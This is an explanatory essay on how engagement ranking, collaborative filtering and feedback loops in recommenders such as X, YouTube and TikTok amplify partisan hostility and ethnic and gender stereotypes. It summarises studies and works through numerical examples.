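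A strong link between hostility and engagement could come from people who follow hostile accounts and would share their posts in any feed. To isolate the ranking's effect, a study has to compare what people see in the ranked feed with what the same people would have seen without the ranking.

### Twitter's ranking in February 2023

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's personalised timeline with a chronological one. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's personalised timeline, hiding them from view during collection. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. On average, 2.35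 tweets appeared in both sets of ten.

Participants then rated all the tweets from both timelines, mixed together in random order. More than half of the participants took part more than once over four waves, and the final dataset contains 1,730 sets of ratings. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each participant rated both timelines instead of being randomly assigned to one, so differences between people can't explain the gap between the timelines.

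For each tweet they considered political, participants marked how far left or right it leaned and whether its author expressed anger, frustration or hostility towards people on the other side. They also rated how the tweet made them feel about people on the left and on the right. Non-political tweets counted as zero on these measures, so a timeline could score higher because it had more political tweets or because its political tweets were more hostile.

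Out-group animosity (hostility towards the other side) was 0.24 standard deviations higher in the engagement-ranked timeline than in the newest-first one. Tweets in the engagement-ranked timeline also left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents and 0.08 better about their own side. The standard deviation is the spread of participants' averages in the newest-first timeline. If those averages followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.24 would move a typical participant from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. That shift is modest for a single sitting, but the ranking produces a new feed every time someone opens the app.

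The largest differences were in anger. Tweet authors' anger was 0.47 standard deviations higher in the engagement-ranked timeline, and 0.75 higher among political tweets alone. The researchers found the same overall pattern when GPT-4, rather than the readers, labelled the tweets.

The participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and 56% of them were Democrats, compared with 43% in the survey. Ranking also partly influences the baseline, a newest-first timeline, because people often follow accounts that the recommender has shown them, and creators may adapt to what ranks well. The true effect could therefore be larger than the study found.

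The study can't show how strongly X's current ranking favours hostile posts, because the Grok-based network that now makes the predictions is newer than the study. Twitter became X five months after the study, and the ranking formula has also changed. In April 2023 it used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, whereas *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August 2026 code, and Mick counts 31 scores in the December version. The 2023 formula gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5, according to Social Media Today. That ratio of 27 to 1 had fallen to 10 to 1 by August 2026. The 2023 formula already included a large penalty for negative feedback, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted.

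### What people said they wanted to see

Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked timeline kept people on the platform longer than the newest-first one, which could mean that people simply enjoy a political fight. Milli and colleagues therefore also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, participants rated the engagement-ranked tweets very slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. What people engaged with and what they said they wanted differed most clearly on politics, where participants rated the tweets chosen by the ranking 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the newest-first timeline.

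The researchers then simulated a timeline from those answers by scoring the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and keeping the top ten, with ties broken at random. The tweets in this timeline were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement-ranked one. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

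Asking users what they want may therefore do little to reduce stereotyping. A resident who is nervous about the hotel might well answer "yes" to the school-run post. The people most likely to answer "no" are the asylum seekers and those who sympathise with them, and their answers would mainly remove such posts from their own feeds. However, the simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, and engagement ranking had picked half of them. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from the other side that readers would welcome. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the timeline became much less hostile, with no extra tilt towards the reader's own side.

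People's bias towards their own race or religion may work differently from their bias towards their own party. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues (2023), which defined groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to content from their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own party more deliberately than their own race or religion. If so, ranking by stated preference might reduce ethnic bias more than partisan bias. But the Facebook result, as they describe it, concerns whose content people see, not how that content portrays anyone.

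A platform can also ask people about their values, so they don't have to rate individual posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes experiments with 141 and 250 people in which users set weights on values and software ranked their feeds by the values that posts expressed. These feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones. Ranking by values wouldn't necessarily reduce stereotypes, because a user who puts a high weight on security might see more posts like the one about the school run.

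### The "ragebait" study of X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), published in PNAS on 17 August, measured the values that posts express and did not measure rage. Some headlines about the paper that month said that X shows people posts that conflict with their values. Others said that X promotes "ragebait", a term that comes from press coverage such as Gault's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

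The researchers recruited 715 active American users of X in September and October 2024, matched to national quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and installed a browser extension that collected their "For You" and "Following" feeds. A language model trained on human ratings labeled the values expressed in each post. The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in "For You". The baseline was what followed accounts had posted, so the study did not examine how X selects posts from accounts that participants did not follow.

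For each participant, the researchers compared the person's ranking of the 19 values with the order in which the algorithm promoted them. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and −1 the reverse. Posts from accounts that participants followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the correlation for the values that the algorithm promoted was −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive (0.04).

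Replies might explain this. Participants mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted less well, with a correlation of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but a formula that weights them heavily could still show users more posts they disagree with. The paper's figures for likes and reposts conflict with Stanford University's summary, which states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

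The evidence about replies is also thin. The analysis of personal engagement covers 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, there were only about 65 replies. The study is observational, and Epstein and colleagues write that future work must test the proposed mechanism causally. They collected the data more than a year before X released the code for its current system. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has since claimed that X cut its recommendations of ragebait by an order of magnitude, according to 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026). This Chinese news report gives no data for the claim.

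The algorithm gave the biggest boost to posts expressing conformity to rules, the security of society and tradition, and it demoted posts expressing caring or concern for all people. The school-run post appeals to safety, so the model might well label it as expressing security. But the model might give the same label to a post about icy roads, so the algorithm could be favouring local safety news in general just as easily as posts that cast a group as a threat.

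### From partisan hostility to stereotypes

Milli and colleagues' survey measured partisan hostility, not ethnic or gender stereotyping, so it would have missed the school-run post. A participant might have marked the post as political and right-leaning. The next question would have been whether it expressed hostility towards people on the left, and the natural answer is no. The post would have added nothing to the hostility score, whereas a tweet calling Republicans liars would have counted in full.

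Neither study tested whether engagement ranking raises stereotyped posts about ethnic groups or women above comparable neutral posts. There is reason to doubt that the partisan result carries over. A partisan attack reaches many people on the side it attacks, and they reliably reply. Two hundred asylum seekers are a tiny part of a town's audience, and many other residents may not notice that the school-run post implies anything about asylum seekers. But replies from worried parents who agree with the post would raise its score just as much as objections would.

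Researchers could begin to test this with existing data. Milli and colleagues have made their data available to other researchers, and their participants rated roughly 30,000 tweets, counting repeats when several people rated the same tweet. If the texts are still accessible, new raters could look for stereotyped framings of particular groups and compare how often they occur in each timeline. Only a small share of the tweets will mention any one group, so the estimates might be imprecise, and they would describe Twitter in 2023. A test of the current system would need new pairs of feeds and records of how often people tap "not interested" on such posts, which outsiders can't get from X's published code.

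## How learned similarity ties groups to topics, roles and search terms

A recommender uses similarity to predict what a user will engage with, assuming that people who behaved alike before will probably like the same things next. If women and men, or a minority and everyone else, have tended to choose different things, the software can pick up the pattern without data on who belongs to which group. It may then offer members of each group a narrower or different selection. In search, learned similarity can also demean the people in the results, because the query changes what a video of them means.

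### Filling in a table of listeners

Collaborative filtering recommends to a user what people with similar behaviour chose. Suppose a podcast service has five listeners and four shows. In this invented table, 1 means the listener finished an episode, −1 means they gave up on it, and a question mark means they never tried it.

| Listener | True crime A | True crime B | Football A | Football B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
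| Ana | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Beth | 1 | ? | −1 | −1 |
| Carl | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | −1 | −1 | 1 | ? |
| Eve | 1 | ? | 1 | ? |

Beth agrees with Ana about everything they have both tried, so the service should recommend True crime B to Beth. By the same reasoning, Dev should get Football B.

Large systems usually compress such a table. The standard method, matrix factorisation, gives every listener and every show an embedding, and adjusts the embeddings until multiplying a listener's by a show's roughly reproduces the known entries. In this example, embeddings of one number each are almost enough. If Ana, Beth and the true crime shows get 1, and Carl, Dev and the football shows get −1, Beth's predicted score for True crime B is 1 × 1 = 1. With longer embeddings, the system multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, which gives the dot product. X uses dot products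 to find posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, but it computes the embeddings with two neural networks, one for users and one for posts.

The table has no column for gender. But if Ana and Beth are women and Carl and Dev are men, the sign of a listener's number reveals their gender. The number describes only taste in podcasts, but taste is correlated with gender among these four people. Any later part of the system that uses the embeddings can therefore treat women and men differently, even if the engineers deliberately left gender out.

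Eve finished a true crime episode and a football episode. Her number would have to be 1 to match the first and −1 to match the second. The best compromise is 0, so the model predicts that she is indifferent to all four shows.

### People with mixed tastes

Longer embeddings help Eve but don't necessarily solve her problem, as Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021) show in *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*. They point out that collaborative filtering carries over dislikes as well as likes. If Eve shares Ana's taste for true crime and Ana dislikes football, the system infers that Eve will dislike football too. When most listeners follow Ana's pattern or Carl's, Eve's own history may not be enough to override that inference.

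Guo and colleagues ask whether a set of items is "jointly accessible", meaning that at least one possible user embedding would make the system recommend exactly that set. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the service places true crime at (1, 0), football at (−1, 0), comedy at (0, 1) and news at (0, −1). A listener at (a, b) gives these topics scores of a, −a, b and −b. For true crime and football to be her top two, a and −a would both have to exceed b and −b. They can't, because at least one of a and −a is zero or less, and at least one of b and −b is zero or more. So no listener can get true crime and football as her top two, even though each topic can rank first for someone. Eve might get true crime and comedy instead, even if she has never finished a comedy episode.

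Their general result concerns the sum of the embeddings in each possible set of K items. If these sums are plotted as points, the system can recommend a set only if its point is a corner of the shape that a rubber band would form around all of them. True crime and football add up to (0, 0), which is in the middle of the square formed by the other sums, so the system can't recommend that pair.

How long would embeddings have to be to make every combination possible? Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derived a minimum for document search. Suppose there are n documents, the system returns k of them, and the lowest-scoring document on the list must beat the best one left off by at least 2γ. The embedding then needs at least this many numbers:

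ln(number of possible k-document sets) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

With a million documents and γ = 0.1, the minimum embedding size is 425 numbers for lists of 100 documents and 3,296 for lists of 1,000. Most web-scale search uses embeddings of fewer than 1,000 numbers. But a feed doesn't need to be able to produce every combination of documents, and the formula doesn't identify which combinations are missing. Guo and colleagues' work suggests that the missing combinations tend to be ones few people like, so the limit mainly affects users with unusual mixtures of interests.

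Guo and colleagues simulated how this could affect a minority, using 20,000 users and 500 items on five topics. A fifth of the users liked a minority topic and one majority topic equally. Everyone else liked two majority topics. The system recommended two items to each user. Recommendations based on users' true tastes would have given minority users about 45% minority-topic items, but the trained system gave them over 99%. It never recommended one item from each topic to a minority user, whereas 30% of the pairs based on true tastes would have mixed topics. In the hotel town, an asylum seeker who likes football and news from home equally would get only news from home.

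The researchers built the minority topic to be unlike the others, so the simulation shows how bad the problem can get but doesn't measure how common it is. They also trained a model on MovieLens, a public dataset of about ten million film ratings. Among 400 popular films, the model could recommend 89% individually, but users received only 8.1% of the possible pairs. The most similar films appeared together almost 100 times as often as the least similar. Some of that gap must reflect real taste, but MovieLens has no record of users' true preferences to compare it with.

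To fix this, Guo and colleagues give each user several embeddings and score an item by whichever fits it best. If Eve has both (1, 0) and (−1, 0), true crime and football each score 1, comedy and news score 0, and she gets the pair she wanted. They prove that every combination of items becomes possible if each user has at least as many embeddings as the list has places and every item can be recommended on its own. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right embeddings.

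According to X's published description, the system uses one embedding per user to find posts from accounts they don't follow, so narrowing could occur at that step. But posts from followed accounts skip it, and the code alone isn't enough to determine how much narrowing remains in the feed.

Compression can also produce the opposite failure. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) models a system that keeps only the strongest patterns in the ratings table. If a minority's tastes account for too little of the table, the system drops them, and minority users get whatever is popular with the majority. The asylum seeker would then see plenty of local football and no news from home. The paper shows that majority users can sometimes fix this by deliberately engaging with a niche item, as long as they don't do it so much that the system wrongly treats them as members of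 the minority. In the paper's survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 had engaged with or avoided content to influence what others saw.

In this research, "stereotyping" means narrowing what a user receives, which is a different problem from portraying asylum seekers as a threat. In *Break Out of a Pigeonhole*, Ahn and Lin (2023) observed that researchers had measured how recommenders distort users' preferences for categories of items, but had not thoroughly defined stereotyping or examined how it relates to users' characteristics.

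### A gender direction in podcast embeddings

The podcast table was invented, but *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation* (2023) describes a test of a real podcast recommender in commercial use. The researchers trained the model that builds the candidate pool twice, once with users' gender as an input and once without. They then took its embeddings for 9,500 women and 9,500 men in the United States, and for 31,181 English-language podcasts.

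They then looked for a gender direction, a line through the embedding space along which women and men differ. The simplest method is to subtract the men's average embedding from the women's. In the toy table, leaving out Eve, the women average 1 and the men −1, so the direction runs from football to true crime. Another method is to train a classifier to separate women from men with a flat boundary, and use the direction perpendicular to it.

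Any two groups of people differ a little by chance, so the researchers required a direction to pass three statistical tests. First, the embeddings of women and men had to align with it differently. Second, their alignment with it had to differ from their alignment with a random direction. Third, their alignment with it had to differ from that of random embeddings. A direction built from randomly matched pairs of one man and one woman failed the third test, and the researchers advise against using it.

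They scored each genre by averaging the cosines between its podcasts' embeddings and the gender direction, with positive scores meaning closer to women. They chose true crime and sport because the service's data showed that true crime's audience was mostly female and sport's was mostly male. With the direction based on averages, true crime scored 0.138 and sport −0.234. Training without gender as an input reduced these scores only slightly, to 0.129 and −0.209, and the gap between the genres stayed at about 1.8 standard deviations. With the classifier's direction, the same change increased true crime's association with women from 0.132 to 0.182.

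The classifier also identified users' gender from their embeddings about 82 to 83% of the time when the model had no gender input, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that saw only the average embedding of a user's top three podcasts did equally well. If an advertising team reused those podcast embeddings, its system could infer gender even if the team had removed the gender field from its own data.

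However, the direction is not a neat scale from female to male. The classifier trained without the gender input labelled about 70% of podcasts with a narrowly male audience as "female". The researchers suggest that it may separate "male" from "not male".

Women on this service did listen to more true crime, so embeddings that predict listening well will carry some of that difference. The researchers are concerned that the system might push people towards gendered habits they would not otherwise have taken up. Their measurements can't show whether this happened, because they compared embeddings with one another, not recommendations with what people would have chosen without them. The tests also covered only an early component of a single system, in a medium with strongly gendered audiences.

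Engineers can try to remove gender from the embeddings. In *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022) trained a recommender against an adversary, a second model trained to predict users' gender from the embeddings. The goal is to make those predictions fail while keeping the recommendations useful. Embeddings can also reveal other attributes, such as age or country. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) extends the method to remove gender and age together. Engineers have to specify each attribute in advance, so the method doesn't protect groups defined by attributes they leave out.

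### 160 automated viewers on YouTube

Outsiders can't inspect YouTube's embeddings, but they can compare what it recommends to accounts with different histories. For *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 160 automated accounts. Half watched videos about cars, sport and gaming, categories that earlier research and audience data had linked to men. The other half watched how-to and style videos and personal vlogs, which the same sources linked to women. Each account watched ten starter videos and then clicked through 150 rounds of recommendations. Throughout, 80% of its viewing came from its assigned categories and 20% from news and politics.

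The accounts received 509,336 recommendations, of which 78,728 were political. In the last 50 rounds, political videos made up 17.2% of recommendations for the female-coded accounts and 13.4% for the male-coded ones, a difference of about one video in every 26 recommendations. Accounts within each group varied a lot, with standard deviations of 10.1 and 7.8 percentage points, so the groups overlapped heavily. Tan and colleagues call the difference relatively modest.

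The mix of political topics differed more. Law and crime made up 17.8% of political videos for male-coded accounts and 9.4% for female-coded accounts, while defence made up 24.5% and 17.3%. International affairs and culture made up larger shares for female-coded accounts. The law and crime result is statistically strong (p = 0.000005), but the defence result is weak (p = 0.043) because about twenty topics were tested and one would be expected to reach that level by chance.

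These are shares of the political videos only, and the female-coded accounts saw more politics overall. Multiplying each topic's average share by the average share of political videos gives a rough estimate for the whole feed. Law and crime made up about 2.4% of all recommendations for male-coded accounts and 1.6% for female-coded ones. Defence made up about 3.3% and 3.0%, so most of the difference in defence disappears. The study also classified videos by topic from their titles, and a title about a trial doesn't show whether the video stereotypes anyone.

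The bigger difficulty is that the experiment defines gender through viewing habits, which builds a stereotype into the test. A woman who watches motor racing, for example, would count as male-coded. The experiment measured how YouTube treats people who watch cars, sport and gaming compared with people who watch tutorials and vlogs. YouTube may have found only that vlog viewers also watch more news, without estimating anyone's gender. To test for gender itself, researchers could give accounts identical viewing histories and different stated genders, but that would miss the indirect route that the podcast study found, in which behaviour stands in for gender.

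Tan and colleagues added a simulation to show how such differences could arise. Each simulated account has a gender label and 21 weights for political issues, which start out random. At each step, an account receives content from other accounts, mostly from those the system rates as similar. The similarity of accounts i and j is:

S = cos(i's weights, j's weights) + β × (1 if i and j have the same gender label, otherwise 0)

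A "temperature", τ, controls how strongly the system favors the most similar accounts. Suppose two accounts' weights are equally similar to a viewer's, but only one account shares the viewer's label. If the bonus for a shared label is β = 0.05 and τ = 0.05 (values chosen for illustration), the system is e^(0.05/0.05), or about 2.7, times as likely to recommend content from the account that shares the label. Over 150 steps, a small bonus of this kind was enough to separate the two groups.

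But adding the bonus assumes much of what the simulation is supposed to explain. If β is 0, the labels have no effect, and nothing makes the accounts separate by gender. Tan and colleagues say they are not identifying YouTube's actual mechanism. The rules are also the same for all 21 issues, so they could explain why two groups drift apart but not why the male-coded group got more crime. A gender bonus isn't needed to explain the experiment, because accounts with different viewing histories would have different embeddings from the start.

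### Slurs as search queries on TikTok

A search engine also matches queries to videos, and a match can demean people whose videos are harmless. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a charity that studies extremism and online hate, tested this in July and August 2024. For *Recommending Hate* (2025), Matlach, Castillo and colleagues searched TikTok for 12 slurs aimed at Black, Romani, and Arab or Muslim women, three each in English, French, German and Hungarian. TikTok blocks some offensive searches, but it didn't block these. The analysts recorded the first 25 results for each slur, 300 images and videos in all.

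In 197 of the 300 results, the people shown apparently belonged to the group that the slur insults. Only 10 results contained the full query in the video, captions, description, hashtags, sound or top ten comments. Of those ten, five were openly hateful, two criticised the use of such slurs, and three were unrelated to them. Many of the other results showed ordinary users who had done nothing to connect themselves to the query.

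A woman's video about her day is harmless in a friend's feed, but when TikTok returns it for a search on a racist insult, she appears as an example of what the insult describes. Her video would correctly get a low toxicity score, so an audit of search has to judge each result together with its query. Matlach and colleagues also warn that someone who searches for a slur may be looking for a person to abuse, and that the results show them potential targets.

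The analysts looked for textual links that might explain the 290 results without the full query:

| Link between query and result | Results |
|---|---|
| Part of the query appeared | 118 |
| A synonym, translation or associated term appeared | 82 |
| A similarly spelled word appeared | 28 |
| No textual link found | 62 |

One German slur for Black women brought up videos containing the word "Nigeria", presumably because TikTok's software treated the query as a misspelling and changed it without telling the user. For the 62 results without a link to the query, Matlach and colleagues suggest that TikTok may have used hidden data, such as labels derived from the images, but they had no access to such data and couldn't check. This would be the most troubling explanation, since it could mean that the system links a slur to people's appearance.

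Matlach and colleagues also ran no neutral queries for comparison. One Hungarian query combined a word that some Romani people use for themselves with a sexist insult. It returned videos by Romani creators, mostly women, who used the first word but not the insult. The researchers conclude that the algorithms appear to have linked the insult to Romani women. Searching for the first word alone would have tested this. If that search had returned just as many women, the insult would not explain why most of the creators were women. The missing comparison weakens claims about how the matching works, but not the finding that searching TikTok for slurs returned videos of ordinary people.

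The analysts counted the 197 videos because people in them looked as if they belonged to the insulted group, but the study's key findings present these as videos in which the algorithms "perpetuated harmful stereotypes". The study doesn't report how often two analysts agreed on these judgments. Romani and Muslim women can be hard to identify by sight, and an analyst who has just typed a slur for Romani women may be quicker to see a Romani woman in the results. Having other analysts code the same videos without knowing the query would show how much knowing it affects the count.

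## How repeated recommendation can enlarge a small skew

A platform uses people's reactions to today's feed to choose tomorrow's, so a slight tilt towards stereotyped posts could grow with every round. Similarly, in a simulation by Tan and colleagues, a small bonus separated accounts by gender over 150 steps. How far the tilt grows depends on how the system uses its logs, whether users' tastes change, and whether creators supply more of what ranks well.

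### Once round the loop

Suppose residents of the hotel town see 1,000 posts about asylum seekers in a week, and 100 of these are stereotyped. Residents click on 6% of the stereotyped posts and 5% of the others, so the platform logs 6 clicks on stereotyped posts and 45 on the rest. It then retrains its model on this log. If the new model gives each kind of post a share of next week's exposure equal to its share of the clicks, stereotyped posts rise from 10% of exposure to 11.8% (6/51), even though residents are no keener on stereotypes than before.

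The growth comes from counting clicks without adjusting for how often posts are shown. A system that divided clicks by showings would learn the same rates every week, 6% for stereotyped posts and 5% for others. If it used those rates to weight a pool in which 10% of posts were stereotyped, those posts would get 11.8% of the places every week. X's network predicts probabilities, which is closer to dividing clicks by showings than to counting clicks alone.

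Dividing by showings can't help with posts that nobody has seen. If the system never shows the post about the language class, the log contains no clicks on it, whether or not residents would be interested. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call this exposure bias. Engineers who treat a missing click as a dislike will train the model to predict that residents dislike language classes. If they leave the post out of the training data, the model has to estimate interest from similar posts. When that estimate is too high, the system shows the post, few people click, and the estimate falls, but an estimate that is too low may keep the post from being shown and so never be corrected.

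The feedback loop can also involve the accounts a user follows. Digital Content Next's *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026) describes research finding that X's algorithmic feed encouraged people to follow new accounts. A resident who follows a police-news account because X recommended it will still get its arrest reports after switching to a newest-first feed.

### Twenty rounds of a small advantage

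The growth is easiest to follow in odds, the number of stereotyped posts divided by the number of others. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise by a factor of 6/5, or 1.2, each week. After five weeks they are 1.2⁵ / 9 ≈ 0.28, which is a share of 22%. The table compares this loop with two versions that slow the growth.

| Week | No brake | Boredom | A fifth of places filled at random |
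|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 22% | 19% | 16% |
| 10 | 41% | 26% | 20% |
| 20 | 81% | 30% | 23% |

In the boredom column, the multiplier falls by 0.01 for every percentage point that the share rises above 10%. At 30% the multiplier is 1, so the share stops growing. In the last column, the platform fills a fifth of the places with random posts from the pool, where stereotyped posts remain at 10%. Engineers call this exploration and use it to learn about posts the model would otherwise not recommend. The share levels off at about 24%, so exploration limits the skew without removing it.

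The figures in the first column also depend on the system training only on last week's clicks. If nine tenths of its training data dated from before the skew began, the first week's rise would be from 10% to 10.2% instead of to 11.8%. They also depend on a continuing supply of new stereotyped posts, because X filters out posts a user has already seen and a feed couldn't otherwise stay 81% stereotyped.

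### Models in which tastes change

The residents in this example have fixed tastes, but in several early models recommendations also change what people like, which gives the loop a second way to grow. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021) summarises one of these models, which other researchers cite under the name of co-author Dimitris Kalimeris. The model scores items by matrix factorisation and picks them at random, with higher-scoring items more likely to appear. After each round, the user's taste moves slightly towards recommended items that suit it and away from those that don't.

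Even with mild drift of this kind, the model has no fixed point (a state in which further recommendations would leave the user's taste unchanged). In simulations, the probability of liking an item rose towards 1 if its score started positive and fell towards 0 otherwise. Amplification was stronger when the system picked its top items more consistently. A user with some initial liking for problematic content got more of it over time, even when it made up a small part of the pool.

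Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, derive how fast such a process runs. Let c be the cosine of the angle between a user's embedding and an item's. Each time the system recommends the item, c² / (1 − c²) grows by a factor of (1 + η)², where η measures how strongly the user's taste responds. If η is about 0.095, the factor is 1.2, and c² follows the first column of the table, rising from 0.10 to 0.22 after five recommendations and 0.41 after ten. A user who starts with a dislike (a negative cosine) moves away from the item at the same rate. In this model, repeatedly showing the school-run post would make some residents like it more and others dislike it more. Dean and Morgenstern note that boredom has the opposite effect, but their model leaves it out.

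The models also suggest ways to slow this process. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, found that a perfectly accurate system that always shows the user's favourites reaches extremes faster than one that learns by trial and error. Random recommendations took the longest, but they also reached extremes eventually. To prevent this, the pool of items must keep growing at a steady rate or faster, so that the system can limit how often it shows any one item. That remedy suits individual posts better than framings, because eight arrest reports count as eight new items even if they all repeat one portrayal of asylum seekers.

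*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024) considers a system that never recommends harmful content, although users can find it elsewhere. If users' tastes are fixed, adding a penalty for harm to the system's objective changes nothing, because every click on a recommendation replaces a click on something worse. But when tastes drift, harmless items can draw users towards harmful ones, and a system that ignores this can do badly. By the same logic, a platform that blocks abuse but recommends polite stereotypes could increase users' interest in abusive content on other sites, though nobody has tested this with stereotypes.

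Bhagat and colleagues report one test on a large video platform, which lowered the rank of videos with borderline nudity for users who had consistently seen a lot of them. Those users saw fewer such videos, and overall engagement rose by 2%. The platform had apparently been showing them more borderline videos than was good for engagement. The result doesn't show that anyone's taste had drifted, since a system that gave too much weight to occasional clicks could also have shown them too many.

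### Women's profiles in a film recommender

The loop can also erase differences between groups. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 rounds of recommendations with a MovieLens dataset of about a million film ratings, only a quarter of them from women. In each round, they trained a recommender on the ratings, simulated which recommended films users would choose, and added those choices to the users' profiles. They tried three recommenders, including one that offered each user the most popular films they hadn't seen.

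With all three, recommendations became more concentrated on popular films, and the genres in women's and men's profiles became more alike. Women's profiles changed more, drifting towards the original average for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings. Men's profiles moved slightly away from that average.

Mansoury and colleagues stress that these changes are in the system's record of users' tastes, not in the tastes themselves. Their simulated users chose films by position in the list, regardless of whether they would enjoy them, so they couldn't resist the drift as real women might. The simulation therefore shows what happens to a minority's profile if people mostly choose films near the top of the list. It covers film genres and does not examine how films portray women.

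In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) gave their simulated users more independence. Users took some items from the recommendations and chose others from a mix of popular items, their own past choices and things they had never tried. Using Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records, the researchers retrained eight recommenders every month for two simulated years. Each user's consumption became less varied over time, and the trend was similar however much users relied on recommendations. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from users repeating their past choices.

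Across all users, consumption became more concentrated on a few items, but the increases shrank as the simulation went on. The Gini coefficient measures this concentration. It is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a single item takes all the sales. The effect depended heavily on the recommender. On the Amazon data, one algorithm raised the coefficient from 0.71 with no reliance on recommendations to 0.95 with full reliance. Another algorithm directed some purchases to niche products.

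### A loop with 1,534 readers

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) tested a feedback loop with live participants. Each person saw ten articles about a single news event from outlets across the American political spectrum, clicked on one, and said whether they would like or share it. These responses changed the order of the articles for the next person. Because all ten articles covered the same event, this is one of the closest experiments to the example of the three posts about the hotel, although the researchers classified outlets by political stance and did not examine wording.

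One version of the ranking counted only clicks and gave everyone the same list. The other kept separate lists for left, centre and right. It gave one point for a click and added 100 for a like or share. In the second version, left- and right-leaning people clicked about 20% more often on the most extreme articles from their own side than in the first. Clicks on centrist articles fell by 15 to 20%. Centrist participants' choices didn't change significantly.

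An earlier stage with 432 people helps explain this. Participants with strong views said they would like or share about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30 to 40% for everyone else. A ranking that rewards likes and shares therefore gives strongly partisan people more influence over what moderates on their side see first. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio find that the same kind of reward amplifies misinformation in a mathematical model.

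In D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations, the averages stabilised after 200 to 300 interactions, and the live lists ran for about 250. The live experiment changed personalisation and the reward together, so it can't separate their effects, but in the simulations personalisation mattered more than the reward. If the most prejudiced residents are also the most likely to reply and repost, stereotyped posts could rise in the same way, but the experiment provides no evidence on whether they are.

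### Creators copy what ranks well

Those ten articles were fixed, but on social media people can see which posts did well last week before they write new ones. Suppose 20 of the 200 posts about asylum seekers resemble the school-run post and get twice the usual number of views. If ten other residents notice and adopt the same framing, 30 of the next 200 posts will be stereotyped. Even a feed that sorts posts only by time will then contain more stereotypes.

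In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" that rewards some messages, shows people what spreads, and gradually changes what is available to everyone. On this view, ranking can make the supply worse even when experiments find little short-term effect on readers' beliefs. The commentary is about misinformation, but the mechanism would work for any framing that people can imitate.

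Creators act on what they believe about the algorithm, which may be wrong. In *The Pin of Shame*, Shim and Jhaver (2025) interviewed creators who pin abusive comments to the top of their own posts. Some did this partly because they thought the algorithm rewarded controversy, and they accepted the emotional strain in return for reach. If a platform stopped rewarding provocation, creators could therefore keep producing plenty of it until they noticed the change. The feedback creators receive is also skewed. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) assumes in its model that creators get feedback only from the people the system shows their content to. Someone who posts about arrests may therefore hear mostly from readers who like arrest reports.

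### Stereotyped video made with AI

Generative AI makes it very easy to copy a successful framing. In November 2025, during a US government shutdown that cut off food benefits, AI-generated videos of fictional Black women boasting that they sold their food stamps for cash spread on TikTok. One woman said she sold $2,000 of benefits a month for as much as $1,500, and another complained about supporting seven children by seven men. According to Greene (2026), in *AI Accounts Are Inventing Fake Black History and Teaching It to Millions*, users made the videos with OpenAI's Sora, and Fox News reported the story as real before correcting it.

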